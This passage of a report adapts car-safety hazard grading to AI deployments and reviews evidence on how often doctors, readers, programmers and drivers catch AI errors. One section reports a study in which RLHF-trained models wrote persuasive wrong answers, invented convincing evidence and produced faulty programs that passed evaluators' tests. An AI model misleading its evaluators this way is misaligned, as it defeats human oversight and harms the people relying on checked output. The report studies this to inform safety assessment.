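NVIDIA does give detectability its own number, in the detailed assessment that scores each hazard from 1 to 64. Simkin and colleagues set out the formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
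| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

Suppose the summariser sometimes writes too high a dose of a drug that builds up in the body over several days. The error has a low frequency (2). The harm is permanent (2) but gradual (0.5), so the middle term is 2.5. The error occurs only in letters with one layout, so it is localised (0.5). If people can easily detect it (0.5), the last term is 1 and the score is 2 × 2.5 × 1 = 5. If it is latent (2), the last term is 2.5 and the score is 2 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 12.5.

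Hiding the error thus multiplies the score by 2.5, which is the largest increase that hiding an error can cause. If the error were random instead of localised, the last term would rise only from 2.5 to 4, a factor of 1.6. In the pharmacist example, the fall in noticing from 99.9% to 80% made harm about 35 times as likely, a change too large for the NVIDIA score to reflect.

The formula includes how often the hazard occurs, which the car grades leave out, but it lacks the second half of controllability, the chance of acting in time. Simkin and colleagues describe this part of the risk as the ability to control or detect an event, but the two attributes measure only how easily people can detect the event and predict where it will occur. An overdose that the patient notices just after swallowing the tablets is easy to detect, so it would score low even if no antidote existed.

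The severity term is stranger. It adds how long the harm lasts to how quickly it begins, but leaves out the amount of harm. A program that instantly and permanently deletes a holiday photograph gets 2 + 2 = 4, the maximum. A contaminated medicine that slowly kills a thousand people gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. If everything else is equal, the lost photograph has the higher score. NVIDIA wanted one scale for different kinds of harm, from safety to discrimination, and speed and duration apply to all of them. But an analyst would have to record the amount of harm elsewhere.

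The company's template for recording a hazard also contains a score that the published scale can't produce. Its example, a model that people could trick into producing disinformation, has an initial score of 49. The middle and last terms are each at most 4, so a frequency of 3 gives at most 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. With a frequency of 4, the two highest possible scores are 4 × 16 = 64 and 4 × 12 = 48, so no hazard can score between 48 and 64.

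If 49 is a mistake for 48, the rest of the template can be consistent. It lists three controls that together reduce the score to 5: a filter that blocks harmful prompts, a limit on how fast people can use the model, and a hidden watermark in the output. That score could result if the filter cuts the frequency from high to very low (4 to 1), the limit makes an instantaneous harm gradual (2 to 0.5), and the watermark changes the hazard from latent to hard to detect (2 to 1). With permanent harm and uniform predictability, that gives 1 × 2.5 × 2 = 5.

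The watermark makes the disinformation detectable only to someone who runs the right software. People can't see or hear it, as Simkin and colleagues acknowledge, so a reader who takes a false article for a real one is no more likely to notice the mistake than without the watermark. As with the pharmacist, an analyst has to specify who is expected to notice the error.

### Drivers who may not be watching

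Carmakers face this problem whenever a car takes over part of the driving. In a 2018 study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Becker and colleagues analysed lane centring, a function that steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. They paired its hazards with 48 driving situations, defined by speed, road type, the driver's manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians. They then considered the same function under six assumptions about automation.

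| Level of automation | Who is watching the road |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | The driver, with help from the car in steering or speed control |
| Level 2, driver engaged | The driver, while the car controls both steering and speed |
| Level 2, driver not engaged | Possibly nobody, though the driver should be |
| Level 3 | The car, until it asks the driver to take over |
| Level 4 | The car, within its operational design domain (ODD) |
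| Level 5 | The car, everywhere |

Becker and colleagues treated the level of automation as part of the car's design rather than as another driving situation. The level can change the grade because it affects whether a driver is available, and therefore how controllable a fault is.

Level 2 appears twice because drivers may not behave as officially assumed. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be able to take the wheel immediately if the lane-centring computer loses power without warning. But the team cited several reports of drivers misusing such systems despite warnings in the owner's manual. It therefore treated inattention as foreseeable misuse and assumed an attentive driver only where the car's design ensures the driver stays engaged.

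The team also looked at how long a distracted driver takes to respond. One study of lane-departure warnings found that drivers began steering about 0.7 seconds after a sound or vibration. Other studies suggested that drivers take around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 25 metres in 0.7 seconds and 360 metres in 10 seconds. The shorter time depends on a warning, which a computer that has lost power may not be able to give.

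Suppose the steering assistance fails on a motorway bend, and the failure is rated S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. If 95% of attentive drivers would keep the car on the road, the controllability rating is C2 and the grade is C. If only 70% of inattentive drivers would, the rating is C3 and the grade is D. These figures and ratings are illustrative, not the study's.

Attention monitoring can itself create a hazard. Becker and colleagues assumed that the system would switch itself off if it found that the driver wasn't engaged. But that would hand the steering to someone who isn't paying attention, and for a moment neither the driver nor the system may be controlling the car. A system that detects when a person has stopped checking therefore also needs a safe way to respond.

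A driver who has noticed a fault also needs a way to control the car. The team gives the example of a car that moves sideways without a command. If the brakes cause it, the driver can still steer, so the grade may be lower. If the steering system causes it, an equally attentive driver may have only the brakes and be less likely to act correctly, so the same hazard may get a higher grade.

A hospital could follow the model of the two versions of Level 2 and grade the summariser twice, once for a pharmacist who reads every letter and once for a pharmacist who has begun to approve summaries without looking. The better grade would count only if the hospital's software ensured that the pharmacist was checking, for example by making the pharmacist type in the dose from the letter before showing the summary. Like the warning in the owner's manual, a written instruction to be careful would not be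 enough.

### Cars with no driver

At Levels 4 and 5, no driver is there to notice a fault or act on it. If an analyst therefore gave every fault C3, the rating would not distinguish a car that can pull over by itself from one that can't. Shinde and colleagues propose replacing the driver's reaction with transferability and predictability.

Transferability measures how well the vehicle can hand control from its main driving system to a backup and reach a safe state in time, without creating new dangers. It runs from T0, where a fully redundant backup takes over without interruption, to T3, where the vehicle has no workable backup. Predictability measures how well other people on the road can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit to a response. It runs from P0 to P3, and the worst of four factors sets the class: whether the vehicle moves as people expect, whether it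 is clear what it will do next, whether its signals match its movements, and whether it brakes or swerves for no visible reason.

The proposal starts with the T number and adds one for P2 or two for P3, up to a maximum of 3.

| Backup | P0 or P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0: seamless | C0 | C1 | C2 |
| T1: reliable, with reduced performance | C1 | C2 | C3 |
| T2: partial or uncertain | C2 | C3 | C3 |
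| T3: none that works | C3 | C3 | C3 |

When a driverless lorry's main computer fails on a motorway, the ratings are again S3 and E4. If a backup can reliably steer the lorry onto the hard shoulder and other drivers can see what it is doing, T1 and P0 give C1, which corresponds to ASIL B. If roadworks block the shoulder, the lorry may have to stop in its lane, which is T2 and gives C2 and ASIL C. If it also stops abruptly without brake lights, the drivers behind can't anticipate it, and the result is C3 and ASIL D.

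Shinde and colleagues want developers to record the gap between the backup as designed and what the vehicle can achieve in a given scene. For the blocked shoulder, the gap is one class, so they would require the developer to qualify the claim, test further, or keep the lorry off such roads. A two-class gap would invalidate the claim for those conditions unless the developer changed the design or the conditions of use.

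Noticing the fault is still part of the calculation, but the vehicle now has to do it. The evidence for transferability includes how long the vehicle takes to detect the fault, start the backup and reach safety. Suppose the vehicle must be safe within five seconds and the backup needs four, which leaves one second to detect the fault. If detection takes two seconds, the vehicle reaches safety a second too late, even though every part of the backup works.

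Switching to a backup works best for faults that the vehicle can detect. A network that wrongly classifies a road as empty with high confidence may produce no fault signal to trigger the switch. Developers can add software that detects unfamiliar inputs, but Lohn notes that this is most useful when the system can then hand control to a human or enter a safe mode. He expects it to become less useful as automation increases.

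The table is also hard to reconcile with the car standard. A seamless backup gives C0, which would mean QM and no ASIL, but analysts aren't supposed to lower a grade because of the item's own safety mechanisms. Shinde and colleagues try to prevent this by forbidding developers to count a backup twice, once in the rating and again as a measure that meets the resulting ASIL. They also present their rating as supporting evidence that doesn't replace the standard's controllability rating or relax the ASIL. But they want this evidence to inform the choice of controllability class, which can change the grade, and they don't fully explain how it could inform that choice without affecting the grade.

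The combination rule is also a convention, as the paper acknowledges. The rule's classes and thresholds need calibration against data. The paper also offers alternative rules, including taking the worse of T and P, which would give a lorry with T2 and P2 a C2 instead of a C3.

Justifying a good class also takes many tests. Shinde and colleagues require developers to use the lower end of a confidence interval rather than the raw success rate. To show with 95% confidence that a backup works at least 99% of the time, a developer would need 299 tests in a row without a failure. To justify a C1 rating for its pharmacist, a hospital would need the pharmacist to catch and stop every one of a similar number of planted errors.

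The patient who reads only the summary is much like the passenger in a driverless car. Software with fixed maximum doses could act as the backup, but it would miss some errors. A dose of morphine that would kill one patient may be normal for another who has taken opioids for years, so a single maximum high enough for the second patient would let through a fatal dose for the first. To catch that error, the software would need each patient's medical history.

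## How often people catch AI errors

The pharmacist's catch rate in the hospital example has so far been an assumption. Researchers have tested how doctors, readers and programmers respond to wrong AI output, and most groups caught well under the 90% of errors needed for a C2.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

One experiment tested a task close to the pharmacist's job. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and looked at what the physicians changed before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that these were inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with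 them adequately. The catch rate was therefore 25% to 35%. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Only one of the 20 sent no errors, according to Medical Economics.

Every physician in this experiment worked from AI drafts, so the results can't show whether they would have made as many mistakes writing the replies themselves. That comparison matters for deciding whether to buy the software, but not for rating controllability.

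An older study of mammograms did have a comparison. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 scans on a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them a suggested category for each, supposedly from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had made up the product and chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers chose the right category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. When it was correct, all three groups scored about 80%. Even good readers would not reach 100%, because rating a mammogram takes judgement, whereas a pharmacist only has to compare two numbers.

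People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group's first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the group with unaltered recommendations.

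These scores cover all six cases, so they give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the physicians scored about 62% on those three (2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7). Using the researchers' adjusted difference between the groups, 18.3 percentage points, gives about 54%. Either figure gives a rating of C3. The physicians were also free to ignore the AI, so some of the correct answers may have come from physicians who never read the wrong advice.

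*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined errors the AI made on its own rather than planted ones. The AI system, CORA, answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answers with their sources and could change their own answers. Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They kept the right answer in 31 of the 48 decisions (64.6%) where they were right at first and CORA was wrong.

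The 64.6% figure overstates how often physicians corrected CORA's errors, because it leaves out the decisions in which both were wrong at first. The published counts imply 44 of these, and the physician didn't reach the right answer in any of them. CORA was therefore wrong in 92 decisions. Physicians were right in 48 of those before they saw CORA's answer and in 31, about a third, afterward. In the other 644 decisions, where CORA was right, their accuracy rose from 73% to 90%.

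So CORA helped the physicians a good deal overall, but they were still a weak check on it. An analyst rating controllability looks only at the 92 decisions. Some of the physicians in the 44 may have realised that CORA was wrong without knowing the right answer. That would be enough if they could then ask a colleague, but the multiple-choice format didn't allow it.

### Readers and programmers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people approve false but fluent text. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge a model's answers to questions about a long passage. The evaluators saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument for it, and had three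 minutes to decide. Ten students with Python experience judged programs in the same way, with ten minutes per program and the chance to run tests.

| Task | Errors caught before RLHF | Errors caught after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | 70% | 52% |

After RLHF, the evaluators did worse than chance on the questions, since each had two possible answers and guessing at random would have caught half of the errors. The retrained model gave more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. The evaluators usually wrote a few simple tests for the programs, and the model's faulty programs often passed all of them.

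The comparison between the two columns is open to a serious objection. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was given no passage. The model being trained could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and learned to be persuasive instead. When the critics repeated one of the three experiments with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

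The critics make a good case that ordinary RLHF need not have this effect. But their objection is about how the model came to write the wrong answers, and it doesn't change the finding that people with the passage in front of them approved between 41% and 70% of those answers. The critics did not repeat the human part of the study.

In a working company, people may not check the work at all. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human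 wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

Those percentages limit the catch rate, however good the reviewers are. If errors are spread evenly over the changes, human reviewers who never missed anything would catch only 68% of them, which is C3. The actual rate could be higher, because the company might have let its safest changes skip human review, and automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end. But He and colleagues did not measure how many errors either kind of reviewer caught.

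They did look at reverts, in which developers undo a change after accepting it, and found that reverts stayed flat as a share of all changes or fell slightly. But developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the revert rate can stay flat even if thinner review lets more errors through. Suppose 2% of changes contain an error and people notice half of them, so 1% of changes are reverted. If errors doubled to 4% and people noticed only a quarter, the revert rate would still be 1%, but three times as many errors would remain in the code. They accept that counting reverts misses defects, and claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

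Review has similarly declined in some open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research code on the code-sharing site GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For those that did, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

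### Drivers who supervise the car

A driver using partial automation has to catch the car's errors at high speed. In March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier at about 70 miles an hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash, and that the driver, who died, had not braked or steered away. He had probably been playing a game on his phone.

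The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sorted 467 crashes by type in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond.

Investigators start from crashes, so they count only the errors that drivers missed. Calculating a catch rate also requires the number that drivers corrected. Drivers would have caught 90% of the errors if they had corrected about 1,900 similar ones over the same period, and 99% if they had corrected about 20,900. The 211 crashes are therefore compatible with C1, C2 or C3. They do show that some drivers stop watching, which supports Becker and colleagues' decision to treat inattention as foreseeable misuse.

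### What changes the catch rate

Expertise helped people catch AI errors in these studies, but not enough to change the rating. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners, and both groups are still C3. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. The doctors with the most to gain from the AI were therefore also exposed to its mistakes.

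The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate, because Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same few minutes and did not try longer limits. The software company offers indirect evidence. As the load doubled, the typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Fatigue may also set in quickly. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of 1,054 people judging news items, accuracy declined after about 30 items. Few people judged that many (the median was 12), and judging whether news is real differs from checking a dose. But a pharmacist with 200 letters to check would pass 30 early in the day.

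The same study found that readers could not tell machine-written news from human-written news, so they can't rely on clumsy wording as a warning sign. Fluent wording may also make people trust an error more, which *Augmentation or erosion?* calls a plausible concern that none of the studies it reviewed had tested directly.

In the CORA study, physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they judged that none of the citations supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought a citation did support it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, a citation seems to protect a reader from a wrong claim only if the reader can see that it doesn't support the claim. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education,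 says that people defer to the AI more when its output is harder to verify. A dose is easier to verify when it is printed in a one-page letter than when the information is spread over a year of hospital records.

An AI's explanation is a poor substitute for the source. When Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased model, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73.0% to 61.7%, according to figures in McKnight's Senior Living. Adding the model's explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

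Whether people see the AI's answer before forming their own also matters, and the order is easy to change. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its answer first. This is another reason to have the pharmacist type in the dose before seeing the AI's answer.

Warnings have a modest effect. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) repeated the design of the Pakistani trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were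 about 15 points higher. Adding this to the 54 to 62% from the earlier trial would give 69 to 77%, which is still C3. This is only a rough estimate because it combines two trials and two versions of ChatGPT. The traffic light would also stay green for any error that the other three models shared.

A system can instead withhold a prediction when its confidence is low, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that the method also increases false negatives, so people miss more of the cases they were looking for. Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's attention warnings, and NHTSA opened another investigation the following April into whether the change was enough.

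The rarity of errors may have the largest effect on how often people catch them, but the experiments provide the least evidence about this factor. Researchers need many errors to get a result in a short session, so their participants saw far more errors than users of a good product would.

| Study | Task | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnosing written cases | 50% | 54–62% (estimate) |
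| Dratsch and colleagues | Rating mammograms | 30%, after ten correct ones | 20–46%, by experience |
| Biro and colleagues | Checking replies to patients | 22% | 25–35% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Answering dermatology questions | 12.5% | 34% |

The tasks differ too much for the last column to show a trend. Catch rates at work could well be lower than these, because a person who has seen a thousand correct summaries has less reason to check the next one closely than a person who has just found two mistakes. They could also be higher, because participants in an experiment know that no real patient will suffer, which could make them less careful than they would be on a ward.

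### How many tests a rating needs

A hospital that wants a better rating than C3 for its pharmacist has to test the pharmacist. The simplest test is to plant errors and see whether any get through. If someone really stops a share *p* of errors, the chance of stopping *n* independent errors in a row is *p*ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true share is at least *p*, a run without misses must be long enough that

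*p*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*p*).

For a 90% catch rate, this gives 28.4, so the hospital needs 29 planted errors. For 99% it needs 299, the same number as for the backup in a driverless vehicle. If someone misses an error, the test can continue, but it will need more planted errors.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at least 90% (C2) | 29 errors | 46 errors | 61 errors |
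| Stops at least 99% (C1) | 299 errors | 473 errors | 628 errors |

By this measure, even the best result in the medical studies doesn't support a C2. The physicians who saw no support in CORA's citations resisted 23 of 25 wrong answers, which is above 90%, but with two misses they would have needed 61 trials.

The same arithmetic applies to carmakers' tests. ISO 26262 describes a test in which 20 drivers each encounter the fault. If all 20 cope, the standard says that this supports a controllability of 85% with 95% confidence (the formula gives 86%). That is a useful indication, but C2 begins at 90%, so a perfect score does not prove even a C2. Showing C2 with the same confidence would require 29 drivers, all of whom cope.

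A good checker can also fail the test. A pharmacist who stops 95% of errors deserves a C2 but has only a 23% chance of stopping 29 in a row. One who stops 99.5% deserves a C1 but has only a 22% chance of stopping 299 in a row. A hospital that expects to prove its rating should plan a longer test that allows some misses. It should also fix the length beforehand, because testing until the results look good does not give 95% confidence in the rating.

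Natural AI errors are hard to collect. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the help of an AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3%. At that rate, collecting 299 natural errors would take about 13,000 diagnoses. Collecting the same number from a summariser that gets one dose in 10,000 wrong would take about three million letters.

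Planting errors is quicker, but it changes what the test measures. If the hospital planted one wrong dose in every hundred letters, it would need 29,900 letters, or about 150 working days for a pharmacist who checks 200 a day. The errors would be a hundred times as common as real ones, which might make the pharmacist more alert than usual. The hospital would also have to make sure no planted dose reached a patient.

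The result also depends on who takes the test. If one pharmacist catches all 299 planted errors, the hospital still doesn't know how many the colleague who covers the night shift would catch. The planted errors also have to resemble the model's own, because someone who catches every tenfold dose may still miss a drug that the summary leaves out. A new version of the model that makes different mistakes therefore needs a new test.

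### The rating for each task

For doctors who use AI to reach a diagnosis, rate a scan or reply to a patient, the studies support a rating of C3. The doctors' overall catch rates range from about 20% to 62%, and neither training nor warnings brought any group near 90%. C3 also fits people who have a few minutes to judge a persuasive argument or an unfamiliar program. Code review is C3 wherever humans look at only two-thirds of the changes, unless the company can show that automated checks catch most of the rest.

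The evidence on drivers does not show how often they catch faults. Under the car standard's rule on reasonable doubt, an analyst should therefore choose C3 for any fault that a Level 2 driver would have to be watching the road to catch, unless the car's design keeps the driver engaged and a test with at least 29 drivers supports a lower rating.

The pharmacist's task is easier than any of these, because the right answer is on the same screen. A careful pharmacist comparing the two numbers might well stop more than 90% of wrong doses, perhaps more than 99%. But the physicians who sent faulty replies also had only short texts to check and still missed most of the errors. Until the hospital runs its own test, the pharmacist's rating should be C3 and the summariser's grade should be ASIL D.

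## How consistently people and models assign the ratings

A second analyst might not have given the summariser an ASIL D. They could count exposure differently or trust the pharmacist more, and changing one rating by one class can move the grade by a level. If competent analysts often differ by two levels, a hospital can't tell whether its D reflects the deployment or the person who rated it.

### Twelve experts and a driverless pod

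In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) tested how consistently twelve people with experience of car safety assessments assigned the ratings. The participants worked in three groups of four and, over several rounds, rated two hazardous events for a pod, a driverless vehicle with a top speed of 25 kilometres an hour and no steering wheel or pedals. The researchers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds and handed out a set of rating rules after the second.

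| Round | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no rules | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2, no rules | C, C and QM | A, A and QM |
| 3, with rules | Three different grades | Three different grades |
| 4, with rules | Groups still disagreed | A, A and A |

In the second round, two groups rated the collision ASIL C, and the third thought ordinary engineering practice was enough. Khastgir and colleagues had expected everyone to choose E4 for exposure, so they wrote no rules for rating it. But exposure ratings for the collision varied more than those for severity or controllability.

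The rules were tables that turned speeds, distances and the time left before a collision into severity and controllability ratings. They helped less than the researchers had hoped, and the controllability ratings varied more when groups used the rules than when they didn't. To shorten the tables for the workshop, the researchers had left out details such as the type of collision, and each group filled the gaps with its own assumptions.

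Rules can also make people agree on a bad rating. In one part of the controllability table, a slow pod with good brakes and more than six metres of space gets C0 if the collision is one to two seconds away, but C1 if it is more than two. Extra time should not make harm harder to avoid. Khastgir and colleagues told participants not to question the rules, and acknowledge that they have not yet established whether the rules are valid.

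The study was small, with only twelve people and two events, and a pod is an unfamiliar vehicle. Engineers would probably agree more often about a braking system if they had already graded several. But most AI deployments are more like the pod, because analysts have few earlier cases to copy and must guess at much of the context.

Consistency is also a problem for established car functions. In *Controlled Natural Languages for Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Chomicz, Müller-Lerwe and colleagues worked with Ford to study the written reasons for ratings in hazard analyses. They consider it difficult to keep teams consistent because the standard defines the three ratings in words that leave room for interpretation. They propose restricting the vocabulary and grammar of these reasons so that software could eventually find cases where two teams had treated similar events differently.

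Hospitals have their own severity scales, and raters apply them inconsistently. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) reports surveys that asked hospital quality and safety managers to score nine incident descriptions. For three of them, fewer than 60% of respondents agreed on a single score. A revised version of the scale improved agreement on some incidents and worsened it on others.

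*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compares two assessors who scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and were within one point of each other in 29. A hazard grade combines three ratings, so disagreements can add up. Suppose two analysts agree on each of S, E and C 60% of the time and otherwise differ by one class, equally often in either direction. If their disagreements are independent, they will reach the same sum only 36% of the time, and their sums will differ by at least two in 16% of cases. Above the QM range, a difference of two in the sum changes the grade by two levels.

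### Nine language models as raters

Language models might rate hazards more cheaply than experts, and perhaps more consistently. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as raters. Its results show how well the models rate car hazards, not how dangerous any AI product is.

The researchers collected 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analyses. All involve the same malfunction, in which the car produces unintended drive force, but the situations vary by manoeuvre, road, weather, visibility, speed and who else is nearby. Each model saw three solved examples, then described and rated the hazard in 1,000 cases set aside for testing. Every model did this twice, once answering directly and once writing out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting), for a total of 18 runs.

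Wu and colleagues scored the ratings mainly by macro-F1, which suits data where some classes are rare. For each class, precision is the share of the model's answers in that class that were right, and recall is the share of the cases belonging to the class that the model found. The two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the classes. Suppose that out of 100 events, 70 are QM, 15 are A, 10 are B and 5 are C. A rater who always answers QM is right 70% of the time. The F1 for QM is 0.82, but it is zero for the other three classes, so the macro-F1 is only about 0.21. A perfect rater scores 1.

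For comparison, the researchers also wrote a few simple rules. Severity, for example, was S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, and otherwise depended on the difference in speed between the two vehicles.

| Rating | Best macro-F1 by a model | Macro-F1 of the simple rules | Model runs that scored below the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
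| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

GPT-5.5 had the best score on everything except exposure, where a Qwen model led. Scores were weakest on controllability. The simple rule for controllability did better than most of the runs, even though it considered only whether a driver was present and whether the other road user was within a safe distance, and never chose C1 or C3.

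Asking the models to reason step by step made them more likely to grade an event QM when engineers had given it an ASIL. This is the most dangerous kind of mistake, because a carmaker that relied on the grade would give the event no special protection against malfunctions. Among events that engineers had graded A, B or C, the share that models graded QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C events alone, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

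Accuracy alone would have hidden this, because the share of correct ASILs rose in at least six of the nine models when they wrote out their reasoning. For one Qwen model, it rose from 23.7% to 53.3%. This is probably because QM is common in the data, so a model that answers QM more often will be right more often while also dismissing more of the serious events. Controllability scores fell in all nine models.

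Models also rated some hazards too high. In one case, a car is slowing from 40 kilometres an hour at a junction when the fault occurs, and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated this S3, E4 and C1, which is ASIL B. The model agreed on severity and exposure but chose C3, which made it ASIL D. Wu and colleagues think the model focused on how bad the collision would be and overlooked the distance. At that speed, a driver who takes a second to react travels about 11 metres before braking, and perhaps another 9 while braking firmly. The unwanted drive force would lengthen the stopping distance, but 33 metres leaves some margin.

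The models were better at some of the descriptive work, and nearly always identified who was at risk. But the best average score for describing how the event unfolds was 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers' conclusion that models write plausible hazard descriptions needs some qualification. The scoring may have been harsh. In one example, the engineers' answer includes a downhill road that the model's answer leaves out, but there is no slope in the scenario as printed.

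The test also covers only one malfunction, and its ratings are unevenly spread. None of the engineers' answers is an ASIL D, so the test can't show whether a model would recognise an event that deserves one. The answers are also less certain than they look, because the two engineers who reviewed each case were checking ratings that other engineers had already made. They agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. But a reviewer is more likely to choose C2 after seeing a colleague's C2 than when rating alone, just as physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its answer first. No other engineers rated the test cases from scratch, so there is no human score to compare with 0.261.

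### The objection to adding ranks

Some researchers reject this kind of scale, no matter how consistently raters use it. Michael Krisper, in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems with tables that turn ranked ratings into a level of risk, and recommends abandoning them.

One problem with multiplying ranks is that the way they are numbered can change which fault scores higher. Ranks give only an order, so people can renumber them without changing their meaning as long as the order stays the same. Suppose an engineer multiplies severity by occurrence, and one fault scores 3 × 3 = 9 while another scores 2 × 4 = 8. If the engineer relabels the fourth rank as 5, the second fault scores 2 × 5 = 10, which is higher than the first, though neither fault has changed.

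A table can also put risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example based on an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high risk. Over a week, the first leak spills 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

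The car table can produce the same error. Suppose 9% of one clinic's letters list a risky drug, and its pharmacist misses 9% of wrong doses. The ratings are S3, E3 and C2, which give a grade of B. At a second clinic, 12% of letters list a risky drug and the pharmacist misses 2% of wrong doses. The ratings are S3, E4 and C2, which give a grade of C. The second clinic gets the higher grade, but a wrong dose would do harm there 0.24% of the time, less than a third of the 0.81% at the first.

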